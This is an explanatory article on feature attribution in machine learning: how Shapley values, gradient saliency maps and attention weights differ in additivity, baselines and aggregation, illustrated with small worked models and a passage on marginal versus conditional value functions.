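# Shapley values, gradient saliency and attention weights as feature attributions: additivity, baselines and aggregation

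## Three ways to score a model's inputs, and what it means for scores to add up

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for its part in that output. Three common kinds of score are Shapley values, which come from game theory; gradients, which come from calculus; and attention weights, which one type of neural network computes as it runs. People often show all three as bar charts or heat maps, but the scores measure different things, and the same arithmetic is not valid for all of them.

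### Models, features and attributions

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of values, called features, and returns a number, called its prediction. A bank's credit model, for example, might take an applicant's income, existing debts and years in the current job, and return a score out of 100. An attribution is the number that a method gives to one feature for one sample, meaning the single input whose prediction needs explaining (in this example, one applicant). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also uses the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where attributions describe how influential each feature was for a specific applicant.

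Suppose a model gives past applicants an average score of 62 and a new applicant a score of 48. An attribution method might assign −9 points to income, −8 to debts and +3 to years in the job. These attributions add up to −14, the difference between the two scores, so the applicant can read them much like an itemised bill. The 62 is the baseline prediction, which is the model's output for a reference input (or its average output for a reference group) that stands for "feature absent". A different reference group would give different attributions, and some methods produce scores that don't add up to the difference from a baseline.

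Features can be columns in a table, but in an image they are usually pixels, and in text they are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, and from component attribution, which traces it to internal parts such as neurons. Researchers have applied Shapley values to all three (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021, *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*), so a reader can't tell from the method's name whether it scored features, training examples or components.

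We also need to specify which output to explain. A model that sorts inputs into classes typically computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, explains the logit. The choice matters because equal additions to the logit can change the probability by different amounts. In a two-class model, logits of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50%, about 88% and about 98%. If two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, the first one added raises the probability by about 38 percentage points and the second by about 10.

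### A small model to work with

A model with two features is enough to show most of the difficulties:

f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Gap from the prediction at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 9 |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on both features jointly. Because of it, the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 2 if x2 is 0 and by 6 if x2 is 1. For x2, the increases are 3 and 7. The two smaller effects add up to 5, which leaves out the interaction, while the two larger ones add up to 13, which counts it twice. Anyone who wants the scores to add up to exactly 9 has to choose how to split the interaction's 4 between x1 and x2.

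### Shapley values, gradients and attention weights

A Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between a model's prediction for a sample and its prediction for the baseline. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players who had contributed unequally. Here the features are the players and the difference in predictions is the payoff. Features are added to the baseline one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the small model, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the sample, x1 adds 2 in one order and 6 in the other, so its Shapley value is 4. x2 adds 3 or 7, so its value is 5. The two values sum to 9, the full difference. Most users encounter Shapley values through SHAP, the framework and software that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified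 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

A gradient is a list of local slopes, one for each feature. The slope for x1 is the rate at which the prediction changes when x1 changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. In the small model it equals 2 + 4·x2, which is 2 at the point (0, 0) and 6 at (1, 1). The slope for x2 is 3 + 4·x1, which is 7 at (1, 1). The calculation uses no baseline, but the model must be smooth enough to have slopes. This rules out ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

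Gradients became a popular way to explain image classifiers after *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed the saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which each pixel has a fixed weight whose size is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They computed the gradient of the class score in a single backward pass and took absolute values; for colour images they kept the largest value across each pixel's channels. A small change to a bright pixel in the resulting map would alter the score a great deal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds that the network is "looking at" such pixels, a common but looser description, since the gradient measures how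 the score would respond to small changes in the image and not how much of the present score each pixel accounts for.

Attention weights exist only in models that use attention, chiefly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and described how it calculates these weights. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and derives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from it. To update a token, an attention layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

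An attention weight is therefore a mixing proportion, and a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. If value vectors were single numbers, a token with weight 0.7 and value 1 would contribute 0.7, while a token with weight 0.3 and value 10 would contribute 3. There are also many weights to choose from, because each layer runs several attention calculations, or heads, side by side, and the network stacks several layers. The original model had eight heads in each of six encoder layers (the encoder is the half that reads the input), so a ten-token sentence produces 4,800 weights there alone. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models more interpretable, since some heads appeared to follow the grammar of the sentence. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that the weights grow more diffuse in the deeper layers, which makes it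 hard to trace a prediction back to particular tokens.

Fields differ widely in which of these scores they use. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, found SHAP in about 21 and Grad-CAM in about 12. Grad-CAM is a relative of the saliency map that weights a network's internal image features by their gradients. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, another 2026 review, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method, attention maps for nine and SHAP for six. Many of the healthcare studies used more than one method, and the results do not always agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that disagreement is expected because the scores measure different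 things.

### Three meanings of "additive"

The A in SHAP stands for "additive", and the literature uses the word, along with "additivity", for at least three separate properties.

In one sense of additivity, a single sample's attributions sum to its prediction minus the baseline prediction. Game theorists usually call this property efficiency, and other authors call it completeness or local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM. Each z is 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ0 is the starting value, and every other φ is a feature's attribution. Their separate condition of local accuracy requires the total to equal the prediction when every feature is present. The "check_additivity" option in the SHAP software checks this sum.

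Efficiency holds for any model, whether or not the model is additive. In the small model, the two features are worth 2 and 3 separately but 9 together because they interact, and their Shapley values still sum to 9. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mistakenly describe SHAP as assuming that a group of features can never be worth more than the sum of its parts. For Lundberg and Lee, linearity of the model is only an optional assumption that makes the values easier to compute.

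Linearity, the property that game theorists usually mean by "additivity", concerns several models and one sample. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution should be the sum of its attributions in the two. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* lists this under "additivity" and gives "local accuracy" a separate entry. In a single survey, Sarpong and Commey use "additive" for methods that aim at efficiency and "additivity" for the linearity axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi justify the requirement on the grounds that an attribution forces a linear description onto a function, so it should preserve any linear structure the function already has. Linearity is also useful in practice because many widely used models are sums of hundreds of small decision trees, and it allows software to attribute each tree separately and add the results.

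Splitting the small model into two parts shows that efficiency and linearity are independent. One part is 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 and the other is 4·x1·x2. The sample is still (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Rule | First part (x1, x2) | Interaction part (x1, x2) | Sum of the parts | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
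| Gap divided in proportion to the gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 4.15, 4.85 |

The gradient satisfies linearity, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, but its scores of 6 and 7 add up to 13, while the gap is 9. The rule in the bottom row, made up for illustration, fails linearity, but its scores always add up to the gap. In a paper, "additive" may therefore mean either property without the other.

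The remaining sense involves one model and many samples. With (0, 0) again as the baseline, the sample (1, 0) has Shapley values of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the sample (1, 1) has values of 4 and 5. The averages are 3 for x1 and 2.5 for x2, which sum to 5.5, the average of the two gaps, 2 and 9. Averaging preserved the sum because both samples had the same baseline and the values kept their signs.

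Published summaries of attributions often drop the signs. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argued for combining many local explanations into a picture of the whole model, which has since become routine. According to *φ-Table* (2025), this is commonly done by averaging the absolute values over a set of samples and reporting a ranking. If debts take 8 points off one applicant's score and add 8 to another's, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 8. The average absolute value is a useful measure of typical size, but it is no longer a share of any prediction gap. *A Survey on Medical Explainable AI (XAI)* states that analysts can aggregate local SHAP values into global explanations "due to their additive property". Additivity does justify signed averages from a common baseline, but not the absolute averages that charts usually show.

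### Four questions for any attribution

These distinctions lead to four questions that a reader can put to any of the three kinds of number.

1. What do the numbers sum to? Shapley values sum to the prediction gap. The slopes of the small model at (1, 1) sum to 13, against a gap of 9 and a prediction of 19. The weights with which one attention head updates one token sum to 1 whatever the model predicts. Even adding two of those weights together is doubtful, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, because the usefulness of one token may depend on the other.

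2. What does zero mean? A Shapley value of zero is relative to a baseline. If the baseline in the small model moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the value for x1 at the sample (1, 1) drops from 4 to 0 and the value for x2 rises from 5 to 7, although neither the model nor the sample has changed. A slope of zero means that the output is flat at that point. Sarpong and Commey warn that a feature may have moved the prediction a long way and still have a slope near zero, if the function has since levelled off. An attention weight of zero means that a token's value vector stayed out of one particular mix.

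3. Do the numbers change with the units, or with the zero point of the feature's own scale? Sundararajan and Najmi call the desirable answer affine scale invariance, and their example is temperature: a feature's attribution should be the same in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. A slope does not pass. An output that rises by 1.8 for each degree Celsius rises by 1 for each degree Fahrenheit. In the credit model, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply its slope by a thousand and could carry it past every other feature in a ranking.

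4. What does an average over samples mean? For Shapley values with a common baseline it is a share of the average gap. For gradients it is an average of slopes at different places, which may describe none of them. Attention weights raise a further difficulty, since the same weight means different things in texts of different length. A weight of 0.1 is an equal share in a ten-token sentence and five times an equal share in one of fifty tokens.

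## How Shapley values divide a prediction

Shapley values sum to the difference between a prediction and its baseline for any model and any sample. This follows from the formula, which depends only on a value function v(S) that defines the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. If N is the full set of features, v(N) is the prediction for the sample, and v(∅) is the baseline prediction, with no features known.

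For the model f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2, with (1, 1) as the sample and (0, 0) as the baseline, the value function gives v(∅) = 10, v({x1}) = 12, v({x2}) = 13 and v({x1, x2}) = 19.

### Two forms of the formula

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, this is the average over all feature orders, which can be written as:

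φi = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φi is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and n! = n·(n − 1)·…·1 is the number of possible orders, which is two for the small model. P is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and P ∪ {i} is that set with i added.

| Order | Change when x1 arrives | Change when x2 arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
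| x1, then x2 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 19 − 12 = 7 | 9 |
| x2, then x1 | 19 − 13 = 6 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With more features, many orders have the same set of features ahead of i. Grouping those orders gives the subset form:

φi = Σ over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i: those features have |S|! possible arrangements, and the ones after i have (n − |S| − 1)!. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set that holds one of the other two features, and 1/3 for the set that holds both.

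A plain average over the sets, though simpler, can give attributions that don't add up to the gap between the sample's output and the baseline's. Consider the product x1·x2·x3, with (1, 1, 1) as the sample and (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. The output is 1 when all three features have their sample values and 0 when any is at its baseline. Adding a given feature therefore changes the output for only one of the four possible sets of other features, so a plain average gives each feature 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the gap unassigned. The Shapley weights give each feature 1/3. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) add in *Feature Attribution*, their Harvard lecture notes, that with many features a plain average would depend almost entirely on sets about half the size of N.

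Lundberg and Lee give the correct formula in their description of earlier methods but not in their main theorem. The theorem sums over sets that already contain i but uses the weights for sets that don't, so the term for the full set includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives the correct weights for sets that contain i, (|S| − 1)!·(n − |S|)!/n!.

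Computing exact values with either form requires evaluating v on all 2^n sets of features, more than a billion for 30 features, so software often estimates the Shapley values from a sample of those sets.

### Why the attributions sum to the gap

The proof of efficiency looks at one order at a time. If three features arrive in the order a, b, c, the changes are

[v({a}) − v(∅)] + [v({a, b}) − v({a})] + [v({a, b, c}) − v({a, b})]

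Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave v({a, b, c}) − v(∅), the full gap. The same cancellation happens in every order and with any number n of features. Since the Shapley values are averages over the orders, their sum is the average of n! identical gaps, which equals the gap.

This argument holds for any model, smooth or stepped, with or without interactions, even if the features are correlated. It also holds for each order before averaging. In the small model, the first order gives 2 and 7, the second gives 6 and 3, and both pairs sum to 9. Efficiency guarantees the total but doesn't determine how it is divided among the features, so a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual attributions are reasonable.

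### Attributions for a sum of models

Linearity also follows from the formula. Suppose a value function u is a weighted sum of two others, u(S) = a·v(S) + b·w(S) for every S. When feature i arrives, the change in u is a times the change in v plus b times the change in w. The formula multiplies these changes by weights that depend only on the number of features, so the same split carries through to the result:

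φi(u) = a·φi(v) + b·φi(w)

This applies to models only if the value function of a combined model is the same combination of the separate models' value functions. With a fixed baseline it always is, because v(S) is the model's output at one particular input. For example, suppose an ensemble averages the small model with a second model, g(x1, x2) = 8 + x1 + 5·x2.

| Model | Baseline prediction | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
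|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| g | 8 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Average of f and g | 9 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The ensemble's attributions are the averages of the separate models' attributions, and they sum to the ensemble's gap of 7.5. A random forest averages its trees in the same way. Boosted trees add their outputs instead. In a classifier that sum is usually a logit, so adding the separate trees' attributions explains the logit rather than the probability.

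Every part of the ensemble must also have the same list of features, including those it ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi's apparent counterexample to linearity does not meet this condition. Their model is y² + x, the sample is (5, 5), and an unknown feature is averaged over the data rows that match the known ones. No other row has x = 5 or y = 5, so knowing either feature identifies the row, and the two features equally split any gap between the prediction and the average. They give y an attribution of 22.5 for y² alone, 0 for x alone and 13.25 for the sum. But the first two figures treat each part as a function of a single feature. If both parts list both features, y receives 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which sum to 13.25.

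### Symmetry, null features and uniqueness

Shapley values also satisfy two other properties. Symmetry requires equal attributions for interchangeable features i and j, meaning that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither. The null player property, which Sundararajan and Najmi call "dummy", requires an attribution of 0 for a feature that never changes v. Symmetry holds because interchangeable features produce the same list of changes, and the null player property holds because a null feature produces only zeros.

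A feature that the model uses can have a Shapley value of 0 if its effects on the prediction cancel across orderings. In the model 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 4·x1·x2, again going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), changing x1 first adds 2 to the prediction and changing it second subtracts 2, so its Shapley value is 0.

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, proved that three axioms determine the value uniquely. Textbooks often list four because they state the null player property separately, while Shapley's efficiency axiom includes it. In Sobolev's statement of that axiom, if v depends only on the players in some group T, the members of T together receive v(T). This assumes that v(∅) is 0, so for a model, one first subtracts the baseline prediction. Taking everyone as T gives ordinary efficiency. Adding a null player to T doesn't change the total, so that player must receive nothing.

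Only one rule satisfies all the axioms, because any value function is a sum of pieces that the axioms divide in only one way. Each piece contributes a fixed amount c once all the features in some set R are known, and nothing before then. The small model has three such pieces: 2 once x1 is known, 3 once x2 is known, and 4 once both are known. Within a piece, features outside R are null and those in R are interchangeable, so the axioms require an equal split of c among the members of R. Linearity then requires adding each feature's shares, which gives x1 a total of 2 + 4/2 = 4 and x2 a total of 3 + 4/2 = 5. Shapley values therefore divide each interaction equally among the features involved, however large or small those features' separate effects are.

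Linearity is the hardest of these axioms to defend as fair. Acharya and de Raaij call it "a nice property" but think a reasonable rule could do without it. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value even if they hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the one in question. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced linearity with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's allocation not fall if the player's contribution to every group rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this property.

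### Lundberg and Lee's explanation model

Lundberg and Lee brought Young's result into machine learning. They treat their additive form, φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM, as a simple model itself. A mapping turns each pattern of present (1) and absent (0) features into an input the original model can process. For an image, a 0 might replace a patch of pixels with the average of its neighbours. They showed that six existing methods fit this form. Two of these are LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a sample, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through a neural network.

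For the small model, the explanation model is 10 + 4·z1 + 5·z2. It gives the correct output when both features are absent (10) and when both are present (19). With only x1 present, it gives 14 instead of 12, and with only x2 present, it gives 15 instead of 13. Some error is unavoidable because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce an interaction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive models that match the original when all features are absent and when all are present, the one that uses Shapley values has the smallest weighted squared error.

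They ask for three properties.

1. Local accuracy: this is efficiency, with φ0 set to the baseline prediction.

2. Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the sample gets an attribution of 0. If the sample has every feature, as is normal for a table of data, this condition has no effect.

3. Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Raising the interaction coefficient in the small model from 4 to 6, for example, changes the contributions of x1 from 2 and 6 to 2 and 8, and its Shapley value rises from 4 to 5.

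Consistency is another name for Young's strong monotonicity. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, and Lundberg and Lee's three properties don't single out the Shapley values without it. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting, but Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample. It uses the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with features that are almost always 0 in the reference data. The rule always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3, instead of averaging over all orders, and attributes to each feature the change when it is added. The first two features get essentially 0 and the third gets 1. Local accuracy holds because these attributions sum to the gap, and missingness holds because no feature is missing. Consistency holds because each attribution is a single contribution, which can't fall when all of that feature's contributions rise. The rule violates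 symmetry, however, because it gives all the credit to one of three interchangeable features.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also provides a counterexample and calls Lundberg and Lee's short proof false. The error undermines their conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, since the fixed order violates neither. SHAP values still satisfy the three properties, and restoring symmetry as a fourth condition repairs the theorem.

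The guarantees can also fail for methods that apply the formula separately to parts of a model. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast approximation for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small components and combines them. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that computes the same product as (x1·x2)·x3. Deep SHAP would give x3 half the credit and x1 and x2 a quarter each. If the network computed x1·(x2·x3), x1 would get half. The attributions still sum to 1, but they depend on how the network groups the multiplications.

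### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Even with symmetry restored, the theorem applies only once someone has chosen v(S). Shapley assumed in 1953 that games are "adequately represented by their characteristic functions", the game theorist's term for v. That may be reasonable for a business partnership, because each group of partners can earn a certain amount without the others. A trained model usually has no defined output for part of an input, so the analyst has to supply a rule for the missing features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses a single formula with three such rules, which fill in missing features from a fixed reference input, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the known features, or from data that match the known features. Each rule defines its own v and so leads to its own set of Shapley values, which is unique for that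 v.

Lundberg and Lee state that their uniqueness result holds for a given mapping from zeros and ones to inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers still cite uniqueness as a reason to prefer particular versions of SHAP, although the theorem gives no reason to choose one version over another. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this family of methods.

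The axioms apply to the value function v, which may behave differently from the model. In the y² + x example, y received an attribution of 2 for the part of the model that consists of x alone. That part ignores y, but y isn't a null player, because learning that y = 5 reveals that x = 5. The null player property holds for v, but a feature the model doesn't use can still receive a nonzero attribution.

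### Logits and probabilities

The choice of output also changes v, and therefore the quantity that the attributions sum to. By linearity, doubling the output doubles every attribution, and adding a constant shifts the baseline prediction but leaves the attributions unchanged. Converting a logit to a probability is nonlinear, however, so it can change the attributions' relative sizes and their order.

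Suppose a two-class model has the logit −2 + 2·x1 − 2.5·x2 + 4·x3, and the sample is again (1, 1, 1) with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline.

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.119 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| x2 | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| x3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| x1, x2 | −2.5 | 0.076 |
| x1, x3 | 4 | 0.982 |
| x2, x3 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5 | 0.818 |

On the logit scale there is no interaction, so each feature makes the same change in every order. On the probability scale, the effect of x1 ranges from 0.065 (when only x2 is present) to 0.440 (when both others are). Applying the subset formula to each column gives these attributions:

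| Output explained | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | −2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Probability | 0.301 | −0.245 | 0.643 | 0.698 |

The sum in the last row comes from unrounded figures. The logit attributions sum to 3.5, which can't be a change in probability. The attribution to x2 is larger in magnitude than the attribution to x1 for the logit, but smaller for the probability. The formula gives most weight to a feature's first and last positions in the order. In those positions, x2 moves the logit from −2 to −4.5 and from 4 to 1.5, across flat parts of the curve, while x1 moves it from −2 to 0 and from −0.5 to 1.5, across steeper parts.

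Logit attributions can be read exactly as multipliers of the odds, which are the probability of the class divided by the probability of the alternative. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so an attribution of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, one of −2.5 by about 0.08, and one of 4 by about 55. Together, the three multiply the odds by about 33.

The example needs three features because, with two features and a single fixed input as the baseline, converting logits to probabilities can't change which attribution is larger in absolute value. For two features, φ1 − φ2 = v({x1}) − v({x2}) and φ1 + φ2 = v(N) − v(∅). The conversion preserves the signs of both right-hand sides, and those signs determine which attribution is larger in absolute value.

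Shapley explanations of a model's logit and its probability can disagree even with only two features if absent features are averaged over a distribution. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million samples from a logit model with two independent, normally distributed features. When the average logit was 1 and the features' contributions to it had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the two explanations disagreed about the sign of an attribution in 10.7% of samples and about the most important feature in 5.5%. When the contributions varied very little, there was almost no disagreement, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

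Some sign changes arise because learning a feature also removes uncertainty. If both features equal their averages and the average logit is positive, the logit attributions are 0, but the probability attributions are positive. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the user acts on, such as the probability when estimating default rates or the accept-or-reject decision when explaining a loan refusal. They also point out that attributions for the decision jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

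Stating that attributions are in log-odds does not specify how v(S) was averaged. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example in which the unknown features leave the log-odds at either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Averaging the log-odds gives v(S) = 2. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 74%, which converts back to log-odds of v(S) = 1.05.

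## The baseline: what an absent feature is replaced with

The three rules for filling in unknown features lead to different value functions, so they can give the same prediction different attributions.

### Three value functions

In the formulas below, x is the sample and S is the set of known features. Baseline Shapley values use a single reference input b for all the other features:

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere)

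Marginal Shapley values use a background set of m data rows. Each row r fills in the unknown features in turn, regardless of what the known features are, and v(S) is the average of the m outputs:

v(S) = (1/m) · Σ over background rows r of f(x on S, r elsewhere)

Conditional Shapley values average the model's predictions over the data that agree with the sample on S. With X for a random draw from the data and E for an expected value, the formula is:

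v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]

Suppose the data for the small model, f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2, contain only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The sample is again (1, 1).

| Value function | v(∅) | v({x1}) | v({x2}) | v({x1, x2}) | Attributions of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 4, 5 |
| Marginal | 14.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 19 | 2, 2.5 |
| Conditional | 14.5 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 2.25, 2.25 |

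With only x1 known, the marginal calculation keeps x1 at 1 and takes x2 from each row. This gives f(1, 0) = 12 and f(1, 1) = 19, which average 15.5. The conditional calculation uses only the rows where x1 is 1. In those rows x2 is also 1, so v({x1}) is 19. Knowing either feature determines the other, so the two split the gap of 4.5 equally.

The marginal values are also the averages of the baseline Shapley values for the two rows. The row (0, 0) gives 4 and 5, the row (1, 1) gives 0 and 0, and the averages are 2 and 2.5. By linearity, the same holds for any model and any background set.

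### When the three agree

If the background set has only one row, marginal values are baseline Shapley values. If the features are independent, the known features carry no information about the others, so marginal and conditional values are equal, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove.

For a linear model, marginal values equal baseline Shapley values with each feature's mean as the baseline, even if the features are correlated. The attribution of feature i is βi·(xi − μi), where βi is the feature's coefficient and μi is its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula. If the features are also independent, all three rules agree.

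Shuffling each column of the background set separately, to make correlated features independent, can change the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x1·x2 with two background rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average prediction over those rows is 0.5, so the attributions at (1, 1) sum to 0.5. Shuffling the columns separately makes all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally likely, which lowers the average prediction to 0.25 and raises the sum of the attributions to 0.75. Software that takes absent features from whole rows can therefore give different results from software that draws each feature separately.

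### Each baseline goes with a different question

In the small model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions at (1, 1) from 4 and 5 to 0 and 7. Adding x1 does not change the prediction, because the sample and the baseline have the same x1. Adding x2 raises the prediction from the new baseline's 12 to 19, whichever feature is added first.

Both sets of attributions are correct. The first explains why the prediction is 19 rather than 10, the output when both features are 0. The second explains why it is 19 rather than 12, the output for a case that differs only in x2. The second set gives x1 an attribution of 0 because x1 has the same value in both inputs and so can't account for the difference between their outputs. The model still uses x1, since setting it to 0 would lower the prediction by 6.

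It can be useful to choose a baseline that shares some of the input's feature values. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get an attribution of exactly 0, and the explanation covers only features within the applicant's control, such as having a high school diploma. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and readers have to keep that choice in mind.

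### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The y² example from the previous section shows how conditional values can credit a feature that has no effect on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi built it from the data below, where ε is a very small probability. The sample is (5, 5).

| Probability | x | y | Prediction (y²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

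The average prediction is about 2.5, so the gap is 22.5. Either feature is enough to identify the first row, so each gets half the gap, 11.25. The baseline and marginal Shapley values for x are zero, because changing x never changes the output.

The previous section's example of an apparent failure of linearity uses the same data. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures on real data, with an ensemble of only two shallow trees. The remedy is again to list every feature for every tree when attributing the trees separately.

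Correlation can also give a conditional attribution the opposite sign to the feature's effect in the model. Another of their examples is the model 100·x + y, with equally common rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the prediction, yet the conditional attribution of y is about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). In these data y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected prediction and learning that y = 1 lowers it.

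Sundararajan and Najmi compared conditional and baseline Shapley values on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, including age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and six blood measurements. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Only BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement had nonzero coefficients. The seven unused features still had nonzero conditional Shapley values, while their baseline Shapley values were 0.

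The conditional values also depended on which patients counted as agreeing with the sample. Exact matches are rare for continuous measurements. If no other patient shares any value with the sample, any single feature identifies the patient, and each of the ten features gets a tenth of the gap between the sample's prediction and the average prediction, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data caused this. Sundararajan and Najmi then accepted near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two settings gave different attributions and they found no clear way to choose between the settings.

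### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. They then assumed independent features so that they could approximate these with marginal averages, which are much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal averages were the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

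Their argument separates a property of the world from the number someone enters into a model. Tall people tend to be heavier, but typing a larger height into a program leaves the weight field unchanged. Judea Pearl's theory of causality makes the same distinction between observing a variable's value and setting it. If an analyst sets the inputs in S, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and the average output is exactly the marginal v(S). This requires only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program, so the analyst doesn't need to know how height and weight affect each other in real people.

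Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. They took βi·(xi − μi) as each feature's true contribution, and marginal values came closer to it than conditional values did. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments show how far conditional values depart from marginal ones but can't show which kind is right.

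Sundararajan and Najmi also object that both kinds can break symmetry by giving different attributions to features that the model treats identically. Suppose the model is x1 + x2 and the features are independent. x1 is 2 in 90% of rows, x2 is 2 in 10%, and each is 1 in the rest. At the sample (2, 2), x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Janzing and colleagues reply that x2 is further from its average and so contributes more to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This seems right if the reader wants to compare the prediction with the average.

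### Inputs that could never occur

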